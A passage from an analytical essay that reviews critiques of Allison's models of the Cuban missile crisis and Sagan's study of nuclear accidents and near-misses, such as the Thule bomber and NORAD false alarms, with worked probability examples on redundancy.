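| Several, with the same goals | Box 3 | Box 4: Model II at first sight |
| Several, with conflicting goals | Box 5: Model III at first sight | Box 6: Models II and III on a closer reading |

Model II, the organizational process model, seems to belong in box 4, since it concerns people of limited rationality who need rules to work together. But Allison also wrote about parochial priorities, and about organizations that steer leaders by offering one real option between two extremes. Those are conflicts over goals, which would put the model in box 6. Model III, the governmental politics model, seems to belong in box 5, because its officials scheme skillfully for influence. But they also misunderstand each other and notice problems too late, so the model fits box 6 as well.

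Because the two models overlap, some events cannot help anyone choose between them. For example, the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly the U-2 could count in favor of either.

Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison had neglected box 3, where everyone is rational and wants the same thing. Even there, people who each see a different part of a confusing situation must work out who should tell what to whom. A nuclear warning system could therefore fail even if nobody in it was foolish or selfish.

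They argue that Allison made Model I too weak for a fair comparison with his other models. An analyst using it looks for the one goal that best explains the missiles in Cuba and tends to discard the rest. But a rational government can have several goals. Moscow might have cared most about the nuclear balance and still have been less willing to send the missiles if doing so had clearly endangered Cuba. Allison's rational actor also makes only one choice, is certain of the results, and faces no later crises in which its reputation will matter.

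The more serious omission is the other government's choices. Allison described a rational choice as picking the best of several options with given consequences. That fits someone acting alone, but in a crisis the consequences depend on what the other government does. Bendor and Hammond illustrated this with a game about inspecting Cuba. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if the United States is not looking closely, and the United States wants to spend resources on a close look only if missiles are coming. Whichever pair of choices the two sides make, one of them will wish it had chosen differently. The only stable solution is for each side to act with some probability, so that the other cannot predict its choice. A rational government might therefore sometimes allow a gap in surveillance, so such a gap need not be a blunder.

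This is not what happened in September 1962, when officials kept the U-2s away from western Cuba because they feared losing one. But it does mean that Allison was arguing partly against a poor version of the rational model. Bendor and Hammond acknowledged that game theorists had made much of their progress on uncertainty after he wrote. The mathematics for the inspection game, however, was in textbooks by 1957.

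### Simple rules can produce complicated behavior

Allison reasoned that organizations follow simple rules, so their behavior must be simple and predictable. His rule that an organization will do tomorrow what it is doing today depends on this inference, which he did not defend. Bendor and Hammond gave several examples in which the inference fails.

One of them concerns an official who has two ways of doing a job and learns by experience. Suppose method X works 80% of the time and method Y works 60% of the time, but the official does not know this. After a success, the official becomes somewhat more likely to use the same method again, and after a failure somewhat less likely. Say the official is now equally likely to use either method. If X succeeds, the chance of using X next time rises from 50% to 55%, a tenth of the way to 100%. If X fails, the chance falls by a tenth, to 45%. The same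 rule applies to Y.

It might seem that the official will eventually settle on X. That never happens, because X fails one time in five and each failure pushes the official back toward Y. When one adds up all the pushes, including those from successes, they cancel on average at the point where failures of X are as frequent as failures of Y. If s is the share of the time that the official uses X, and p and q are the chances that X and Y succeed, then

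s(1 − p) = (1 − s)(1 − q)

s = (1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, s is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so in the long run the official uses the worse method a third of the time. If the habit changes slowly, an observer who always predicts "the same as last time" will be right only about 56% of the time. An official who knew the odds and calculated perfectly would use X every time. Allison's rule of inference would therefore work better on a rational actor than on an official who acts from habit.

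Chess, which Allison had used to introduce his models, is another example. It has only six kinds of pieces, each with a few permitted moves, but nobody could ever play through all the possible games. A navy has more than six kinds of ships, and each ship has many procedures. Leaders can therefore combine even a short list of routines in a very large number of ways.

Bendor and Hammond also denied that an organization must be as limited in its rationality as its members. When the US Navy was developing the Polaris submarine missile, it had several teams work independently on a key component. If five teams each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But a retaliatory force that depends on five steps all succeeding, each with the same 40% chance, has only a 1% chance of working. Whether an organization magnifies its members' failures or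 makes up for them depends on how it arranges their work and on whether the failures are independent, as both calculations assume.

They suggested that Allison went wrong by comparing organizations with a perfectly rational individual, which made their routines look like defects. Herbert Simon had compared organizations with an ordinary person working alone. By that standard, routines are useful because they let organizations do things one person could not, such as run a blockade.

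This does not prove that any real agency behaves like the official with two methods, and Bendor and Hammond did not claim that one does. The fleet at Pearl Harbor did behave as the rule predicts. But if the rule does not follow from the theory, its support has to come from cases like that one, and an analyst who wants to apply it needs to know the particular routine.

### Whose bureaucracy is it?

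The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison had treated the president as if he were controlled by officials he had chosen. Krasner pointed out that presidents appoint department heads, can dismiss them, influence their budgets and decide whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy, for example, had a role in the Cuban missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, although his job as attorney general did not entitle him to one.

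Krasner also found that officials often do not take the positions their departments' interests would predict. Robert McNamara ran the Defense Department but was among the least warlike of Kennedy's advisers at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense again favored diplomacy, while the secretary of state defended the military. A theory that policy changes through small adjustments to routine also could not explain why Richard Nixon suddenly went to Communist China after two decades of American hostility toward it.

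Krasner also objected on moral grounds that if bureaucracies determine policy, voters have no reason to punish a president, since the next one will be just as constrained. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked for Kennedy, called Vietnam a war that no president had "desired or intended." Krasner thought leaders would find such explanations convenient, because it is better to look ineffectual than evil. That does not make the explanations false, though. His stronger argument was that bureaucracies make policy on their own only when the president is not attending to the matter, and the president decides what to attend to.

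That works well for a decision such as whether to bomb Cuba, but less well for the thousands of ships, aircraft and missile crews that go on alert at the same time, because no president can watch them all. Krasner conceded this point. He found Allison far more convincing on how the government carried out its policy than on how Kennedy chose it, and concluded that the risks in 1962 "were even greater than the President knew."

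Other critics focused on bargaining. Robert Art argued in 1973 that the president has more freedom to do what he wants when senior advisers disagree, and that they often agree, as they did on using force in Korea in 1950 and the Dominican Republic in 1965. Bendor and Hammond added that a disagreement need not come from conflicting goals. Two advisers who both want the missiles gone without a war may disagree about what an air strike would do, so they have reason to try persuasion before trading favors. The blockade was also the option that Kennedy and his closest associates had come to prefer, whereas a compromise that nobody intended should have left him with something else.

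Allison also wrote little about the hierarchy in which bureaucratic politics takes place. The hierarchy's shape can affect the decision even if every official is rational. In the cabinet described earlier, a majority prefers attack to blockade, blockade to waiting, and waiting to attack. If the first committee compares attack with blockade and sends the winner up to be compared with waiting, the government waits. If it instead compares blockade with waiting and sends the winner up to be compared with attack, the government attacks. Bendor and Hammond wanted a theory of bureaucratic politics to account for such effects. They thought Model III included so many influences, down to the officials' personalities, that it could hardly exclude any outcome.

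Hoyt (2000) reports in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* that Art and, in 1992, the political scientist David Welch made a similar complaint about "where you stand depends on where you sit." Allison let other interests affect an official's policy position too, so nobody can say in advance when the job will decide it. Hoyt adds that researchers who tried to measure the link between jobs and policy positions had failed to find one.

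### What the tapes did to the American story

Early books about the crisis, many by Kennedy's friends and aides, described it as a victory won by brilliant management. Morgan (2023) recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that later research described it instead as a dangerous draw, which both sides reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and luck. Allison had relied on the early books and on interviews with participants, so the later research was bound to weaken some of his evidence.

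Allison's claim about the air strike has held up badly. He argued that Kennedy gave up on a surgical strike partly because a manual wrongly classified the missiles as "mobile," but that word probably made little difference. On the tape of October 16, the first day of discussions, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that a strike would never be 100% effective. Krasner noted that American intelligence sent 85 low-level flights over Cuba after Kennedy's speech of October 22, which suggests that it did not trust the 20 earlier U-2 flights to have found every missile. Kennedy also had reason to doubt military estimates, having believed overconfident ones before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Allison was right that the military chiefs shaped the options, since they pressed for a much larger attack than Kennedy had in mind.

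Allison also made too much of the delay in finding the missiles. Ten days passed between the decision to fly over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Krasner attributed only the first five to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. Engine failure and bad weather accounted for the rest. The September decision to avoid the area also suited Kennedy, who was publicly defending his restraint over Cuba.

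The story that the Navy ignored an order to move its blockade line closer to Cuba was always speculative, and it should not count as evidence. Allison placed the destroyer *John R. Pierce* on an original line 500 miles out. But Krasner, who repeated the story, wrote that Kennedy had ordered the Navy to pull the line in from 800 miles to 500. If those figures are right, a destroyer 500 miles out was where Kennedy wanted it. In any case, a ship's position cannot show whether an order reached its captain.

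Evidence about the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles in Turkey within range of the Soviet Union, weakens the bureaucratic account more. The Eisenhower administration had decided to base such missiles in Europe largely to strengthen NATO, according to Bernstein in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and they went into service in Turkey under Kennedy. Allison's 1971 book repeated a story from Robert Kennedy's memoirs, in which the president had ordered their removal months earlier and was angry to learn during the crisis that the bureaucracy had not obeyed. That would be a perfect example of Model II, but the presidential memorandum of August 1962 was only a request to find out what could be done to get the missiles out of Turkey. On the October 16 tape, Kennedy compared Khrushchev's move to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be very dangerous, and an adviser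 reminded him that it had done so.

The tapes also show that Kennedy himself settled the crisis. On October 27 he kept returning to a trade of the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, while most of his advisers argued against it. That evening his brother offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiters. The United States would never publicly acknowledge the Jupiter part of the offer, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* relates. Kennedy kept it from much of the ExCom too, and Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how he protected the secret at the expense of his ambassador to the United Nations. In this he was closer to Krasner's president than to Allison's bargainer. The secrecy also exposes a weakness in the method Allison recommended for Model III, since he interviewed participants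 and some of them had agreed to hide the most important bargain of the crisis.

Krasner had wondered why Kennedy would risk nuclear war over missiles that he knew did not greatly change the military balance. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes a tape that gives part of the answer. Kennedy told the ExCom that he should have said in September that "we don't care" about missiles in Cuba. But he had warned that the United States would not allow them, and he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. A rational actor who cares about later crises could reason this way, but Allison's simplified Model I cannot account for such reasoning.

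### Palm trees and an unauthorized missile

Evidence from the Soviet side has been more favorable to Allison. He had asked why the Soviet Union took such trouble to ship the missiles in secret but then built the sites in plain view, in the same pattern it used at home. He answered that the crews were following their routine, because they had never needed to hide their sites in the Soviet Union.

In *Blundering on the brink* (2023), the historians Radchenko and Zubok describe documents that record a somewhat different failure. Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July 1962 General Igor Statsenko flew over the proposed sites and saw that this was absurd, because the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues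 told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

So Allison was right to expect a failure in the organization, although the officers on the spot did notice the problem, which he did not quite expect, and the failure was in passing it upward. Khrushchev also deserves some of the blame. According to HistoryNet, his colleague Anastas Mikoyan had already told him that the palms were too thin to hide the launchers, and Khrushchev told Mikoyan to stop talking about it.

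These findings also cast doubt on attempts to infer Soviet aims by asking what goal would make the deployment sensible. Radchenko and Zubok describe a badly planned gamble by Khrushchev, who resented American assertiveness in Europe and feared an invasion of Cuba. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, relays the historian Sheldon Stern's view that the Jupiters were a key reason for the deployment. Some historians emphasize Berlin, but H-Diplo reports that Welch and Don Munton considered it the least plausible motive because no document or testimony supports it. Khrushchev may well have had several motives, as Bendor and Hammond suggested.

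Allison's best case is the downing of a U-2 over Cuba on October 27, 1962, although he could not have told it properly in 1971. A Soviet antiaircraft missile hit the plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers in Cuba were expecting an American attack. Two generals, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, could not reach their commander and gave the order to fire on their own authority. Nobody in Moscow had approved it, and the Soviet defense minister later told the command in Cuba that it had been too hasty.

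In Washington, the ExCom assumed the Soviet government had ordered the attack. On the tape, Kennedy called it "much of an escalation by them." His advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb an antiaircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy stopped them. The unitary-actor assumption led a group of capable people to misread the most dangerous event of the crisis while it was happening. But Kennedy's veto supports Krasner, because it mattered a great deal that one man could overrule the rest.

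The shooting does not fit neatly into Model II either. The generals used their own judgment rather than mechanically following a routine, because the system had left them able to fire without asking. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* lists the shooting with other possible flashpoints of that kind, including American fighters that carried nuclear-tipped missiles as standard procedure. The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to another flashpoint that same day.

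### Questions to ask, and forecasts nobody can make

Allison and his defenders have answered some of these criticisms. He had described his original accounts of the blockade as ways of generating hypotheses rather than testing them. In the 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow presented the models as lenses that affect what an analyst looks for and concludes. They used the tapes and Soviet files, and they rejected the strict claim that an official's job determines his position, though they still thought the job strongly influences him. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, recognized the book's influence but contended that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the old conceptual problems in place.

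Calling Allison's models lenses protects them from refutation, but it also means that explaining the Cuban missile crisis well cannot confirm them. In his 1969 article, Allison had said that he was aiming at explanation and, by implication, prediction. His ranking of organizations above the nuclear balance as a source of danger is a claim about the world, so it needs its own evidence.

Hoyt offered a better defense by narrowing the theory. He expected bureaucratic politics to matter only when a group makes the decision, its members disagree, and no one person can settle the question. Kennedy could settle it, so Hoyt thought the crisis was a poor choice of case and the critics were wrong to reject the whole approach because of it. Kessler (2003), in *Military Intervention*, similarly found that organizations did much to shape the choices in the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion and the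 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but that the president or the Soviet general secretary made the final decision.

Analysts can learn less about nuclear deterrence from Allison's models than he claimed, but still a good deal. His account of how Kennedy reached his decisions is weak. But each release of documents has strengthened his warning that leaders do not control, or even know about, everything their forces do. An analyst can turn that warning into questions about any nuclear force, such as who can fire without asking, what they will do if they lose contact with headquarters, and which bad news their superiors are unlikely to pass on. If the ExCom had put those questions to an expert on Soviet air defense in October 1962, it might have doubted that Khrushchev had ordered the attack on the U-2. But it could not have used Model II to predict that two generals would fire that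 Saturday morning, or to estimate how likely they were to do so.

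## What did Sagan find when he tested nuclear safety?

Sagan drew on research into industrial disasters to work out where a nuclear force was likely to have accidents. Scholars in that field disagreed about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology for decades without a catastrophe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified American records to test which of the two camps' opposite predictions better fitted the nuclear force.

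### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He blamed the plant's design more than its operators, and argued that two features make such accidents likely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.

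Perrow concluded that a complex system in which failures spread quickly will sometimes fail badly whatever its managers do, because a small failure can set off others before anyone works out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Universities and assembly lines each have only one of these features. A university is complex, but its staff usually have weeks to sort out a mistake, while a jam on an assembly line spreads quickly but everyone can see where it started.

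Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered him with high reliability theory. They had studied organizations such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which handle great hazards every day and seldom have serious accidents. They did not think the people in these organizations were perfectly rational. *High reliability organizations* quotes Sagan's description of their belief that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties."

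The table gives the main disagreements, following *Sagan (The origins of accidents)*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides on the book's first chapter.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can make it the priority | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | Duplicate parts and people make the system safer | They add complexity and can cause accidents |
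| Authority | People on the spot can respond quickly and flexibly | Complexity calls for local judgment, but tight coupling calls for central control |
| Training | Constant practice keeps standards high | Nobody can rehearse an accident that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Trial and error, helped by simulation, corrects mistakes | Denial, poor reporting and rewritten history get in the way |

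In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory, arguing that rival interests inside an organization also make accidents more likely. After an accident, senior people have good reason to blame the operator, because this clears them of responsibility and firing someone costs less than changing the procedures. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting their mistakes, and the organization loses the information it needs to learn. Politics can also lead an organization to add backup safety devices, either because it has to look as if it is doing something or because one of its units wants the money and independence that come with running them. Sagan also doubted the value of a strong culture, since fiercely loyal members may cover up the organization's failures.

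### A hard test for the pessimists

Sagan chose the American nuclear force because the optimists seemed likely to be right about it. It had never caused an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion, and its leaders cared enormously about avoiding both. The military kept its members apart from civilian life, trained them intensively and could punish disobedience, all of which should have helped prevent accidents. Secrecy also made any problems hard for an outsider to find. If the pessimists' predictions held even here, they would probably hold for chemical plants and oil tankers too.

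The nuclear force was a hard case for the pessimists' claims about goals and discipline, but a favorable one for their claims about structure. Sagan himself described large arsenals as complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, because they must be able to retaliate promptly, and Perrow expected the most trouble under those conditions.

The government also made two demands of its nuclear forces that were difficult to combine. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the closing pages of the book, where Sagan explained that leaders wanted the forces always to be effective, even after a catastrophic attack, and never to have a serious accident or unauthorized launch. Keeping armed bombers in the air helps with the first demand but makes the second harder to meet.

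No accidental nuclear war had happened, so Sagan identified the times and places where normal accident theory led him to expect trouble and searched the records for it. Near-accidents are hard to interpret as evidence because each one also ended safely. But Sagan could check whether the backups had worked as designed, whether people had reported their mistakes and whether anyone had changed the procedures afterward.

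### A bear, a test launch and a hidden shortcut

The United States ranks its military readiness on a scale from DEFCON 5 (peacetime) to DEFCON 1 (war). During the Cuban missile crisis, U.S. forces went to DEFCON 3, and on October 24, 1962, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2. In *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, Phillips lists eleven dangerous events connected with the crisis and follows Sagan's book where accounts differ.

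Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the security fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the takeoff klaxon for the base's F-106A interceptors, which carried nuclear weapons. The Air Force held no drills at DEFCON 3, and the pilots, who knew this, believed that World War III had started. The base contacted Duluth and discovered the mistake, but by then the planes were starting down the runway, and someone had to race out from the command center in a car to stop them.

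This is close to what Perrow's theory predicts. The bad wiring did no harm until a guard in another state pulled an alarm, and the sensible rule against practice alerts ruled out a drill, the most reassuring explanation for the noise. The incident also supports the optimists, because people at the base caught the error in time. The planes were interceptors, designed to shoot down bombers, so they could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The immediate danger was that a nuclear weapon would explode over North America during a crisis without an order from Washington.

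At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. The tenth was an Atlas already scheduled for a test flight. Its crew launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26, without further orders from Washington. (Phillips calls the missile a Titan, but Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan identifying it as an Atlas.) The base followed its pre-crisis plan, as Allison's rule of inference would predict. Sagan found that nobody responsible had considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence officers who had learned about the nine warheads. Those officers would have had trouble detecting the launch, however, because the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962.

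The most troubling case was at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force was installing its new Minuteman missiles. Crews rushed to get them ready and skipped the normal handover procedures and safety checks. According to Phillips, no armed guards were available to escort the launch equipment and codes from their separate storage, so the crews put everything in the silo. A single operator could then have launched a fully armed missile. Sagan wrote more bluntly that the officers had rigged the missiles to give themselves the independent ability to launch. When investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities.

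Perrow's ideas about complexity do little to explain this, since the officers understood what they were doing. Sagan's point about blame explains it much better. The case also weakens Waltz's argument that nuclear states will take good care of their weapons because they have a strong incentive to. The United States had a strong interest in preventing unauthorized launches, but the officers at Malmstrom had an interest in getting their missiles ready and in hiding how they had done it.

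### Lost over Siberia

On the night of October 26, an Air Force U-2 pilot left Alaska for the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. Such flights had nothing to do with Cuba, and nobody had thought to cancel them. The pilot could check his position only with a sextant, and the northern lights spoiled his readings. He strayed over the Chukotski Peninsula in eastern Siberia, where Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down. His command post told him by radio to fly due east, but he ran out of fuel over Siberia. The Air Force sent F-102A fighters to escort him as he glided back to Alaska and to keep the Soviet planes out of American airspace. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles, which any of their pilots could have fired at his own discretion.

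The Air Force already knew that its crews could get lost in the Arctic. A U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace in August, and commanders had since told the pilots to stay at least 100 miles away, but that order was little help if a pilot was lost. Also in August, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons had flown 20 degrees off course and come within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Officials decided to move the bombers to a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so the bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

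Two days after the U-2 took off, the warning system gave a dangerous false alarm. Just before 9 a.m. on October 28, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. All of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian organization that watched for an attack, went on alert. Nothing exploded at 9:02. An operator had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and the crew had confused the simulation with what the radar was tracking.

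Two safeguards should have exposed the mistake. Other radars should have covered the same area, but they were not operating. Another facility normally told Moorestown when to expect satellites, but it had been doing other work since the crisis began. That afternoon a new radar site at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD officers thought the report came from Moorestown and so trusted it more, but they soon doubted it when no explosion followed.

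Political leaders did not fully control the alert. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's military commander, General Lauris Norstad, agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several of Norstad's subordinates raised the alert at their own bases anyway. The head of British Bomber Command shortened his force's launch time to 15 minutes without Macmillan's authorization. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled all of these actions, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been small, given the "prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders."

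Sagan concluded that the military had learned very little. It did not change the relevant procedures after the events at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Moorestown, because higher authorities either never heard about the problems or did not recognize them. It repeated risky operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973, when Egypt and Israel were at war. During the alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a base in Michigan accidentally set off the whole alarm system, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer called them back.

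Some people did learn, though. On October 26, 1962, a test missile launched from Florida briefly worried radar operators at Moorestown. Officials then ordered that radar sites receive advance notice of test launches. They could fix this problem because they had noticed it and nobody had a reason to hide it.

### How three backups can fail together

The optimists' case for redundancy rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a command post has three channels that would tell it about an attack, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

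0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that knocks out all three at once. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each channel also fails separately with probability 0.009. The chance of losing all three is then about

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times worse. More channels of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth would lower the first figure to 1 in 100 million and leave the second at about 1 in 1,000.

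SAC discovered such a shared cause on November 24, 1961, when all its lines to NORAD failed at once. The lines followed several routes, including commercial telephone circuits, and were supposed to be independent, but Phillips explains that every route passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Because a simultaneous failure looked like enemy action, B-52 crews across the United States started their engines.

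Channels can also report attacks that are not happening. Suppose each of the three has a 1-in-100 chance of a false alarm and a 1-in-100 chance of missing a real attack, and that all these errors are independent. The risks then depend on how many channels must report an attack before the command post acts.

| The command post acts when | Chance of missing a real attack | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
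|---|---|---|
| Any one channel reports an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 34 |
| At least two do | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| All three do | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The top row suits a government that wants to always be able to retaliate, and the bottom row suits one that wants to never fire by mistake. If a tenth of the errors share a cause, no rule can reduce either risk much below 1 in 1,000.

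### The bomber over Thule

One of America's main early-warning radars stood at Thule, in Greenland. If SAC lost contact with it, the cause might be a broken link or the start of a Soviet attack. NORAD therefore installed "bomb alarms" at the base, sensors that would detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and send a red signal before the blast destroyed them. SAC wanted to be certain and to have a source of warning that it controlled, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead so that its crew could see whether the base was still there. The bomber carried nuclear bombs because it belonged to the force that SAC kept in the air in case of war.

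In November 1961, the bomber near Thule served its purpose. When the lines went dead, SAC reached it by radio, and its crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place.

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the bomber on duty. The crew bailed out before they could tell SAC headquarters, and the empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles away. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that it was carrying four bombs. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Designers could not yet guarantee that an accidental detonation of a bomb's conventional explosives would never set off a nuclear one.

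If one of the bombs had exploded, the bomb alarm would have shown red, the radio link to Thule would have gone dead, and nobody on the B-52 would have answered. All three signals would have falsely indicated an attack, because the B-52 that served as the backup would have caused them all. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined this. The White House could not have foreseen it either, since the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flights near Thule.

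According to *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, Fred Iklé, a former under secretary of defense, believed that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the United States "very close to the edge of nuclear war by accident." SAC would still have had radars in Alaska and England, and might have noticed that they were tracking no missiles. But SAC expected a war to start with an attack on Thule.

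The government ended the airborne alert the day after the crash. Officials also set stricter limits on the probability that a bomb would go off by accident, and Sandia, one of the laboratories that designed the bombs, gave a new department responsibility for weapon safety. SAC learned less and, Sagan found, went on planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises, although a plane without bombs could have watched the base just as well.

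Sagan later applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear plants, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, led many people to call for more of them. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security. One reason is that any guard might help thieves. If 1 guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including a traitor, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Guards may also leave the work to each other, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of these three effects. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replies that, as Sagan acknowledged, such arguments show only that planners should think carefully about the size of a guard force. More guards could still bring a large benefit.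 The calculation with the three channels leads to the same conclusion, because even with a shared cause, three channels fail together only a tenth as often as one channel fails alone.

### Attacks that existed only on screens

On the morning of November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and two Pentagon command centers showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing.

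Software that simulated an attack had somehow got from a test into the live warning display. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Seventeen years after the false alarm at Moorestown, NORAD was still running simulated attacks on equipment that was watching for real ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Air Force had accepted NORAD's computers that September despite their known deficiencies, and blamed poor planning and management.

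The next failure began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty officer sent the bomber crews to their planes anyway and had them start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then the screen showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command center received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

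By then all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference," the second of three levels of alarm, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the routine for such a conference included getting the Pacific commander's airborne command post ready to fly. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

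Investigators traced the fault to a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Nobody at NORAD could see this because NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. It succeeded, but the run produced another false warning, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again.

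(Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, once received a call at 3 a.m. about 2,200 incoming missiles, and was a minute from waking Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979. But Phillips dates that alarm to 8:50 in the morning, so the call fits better with June 3, when a faulty chip was turning zeros into twos.)

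NORAD did learn from these failures. It had launched ten fighters in November but launched none in June. It built a separate center for running tests, changed the format of its routine message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, but now he usually had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This change moved SAC from the top row of the table toward the middle one. GAO officials testified in 1985 that the repairs had cost more than $16 million. The GAO found that the false reports had become a familiar problem by then and had not stopped.

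Hart and Goldwater thought that "in a real sense the total system worked properly," because people had recognized the computer's mistake. They worried more about the management of the warning system, which the Air Force had divided among four commands, although they found no evidence that the division had contributed to the false alarms. They also asked whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack if the first data about it had made no sense. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts and to rely on "human safeguards."

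Sagan thought officials were drawing the wrong lesson. By blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, they avoided asking why one chip could send bomber crews running to their planes. He also pointed out that conditions had been fairly calm, and that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had tested missiles that night or the two countries had been in a crisis. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

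### What can the optimists say?

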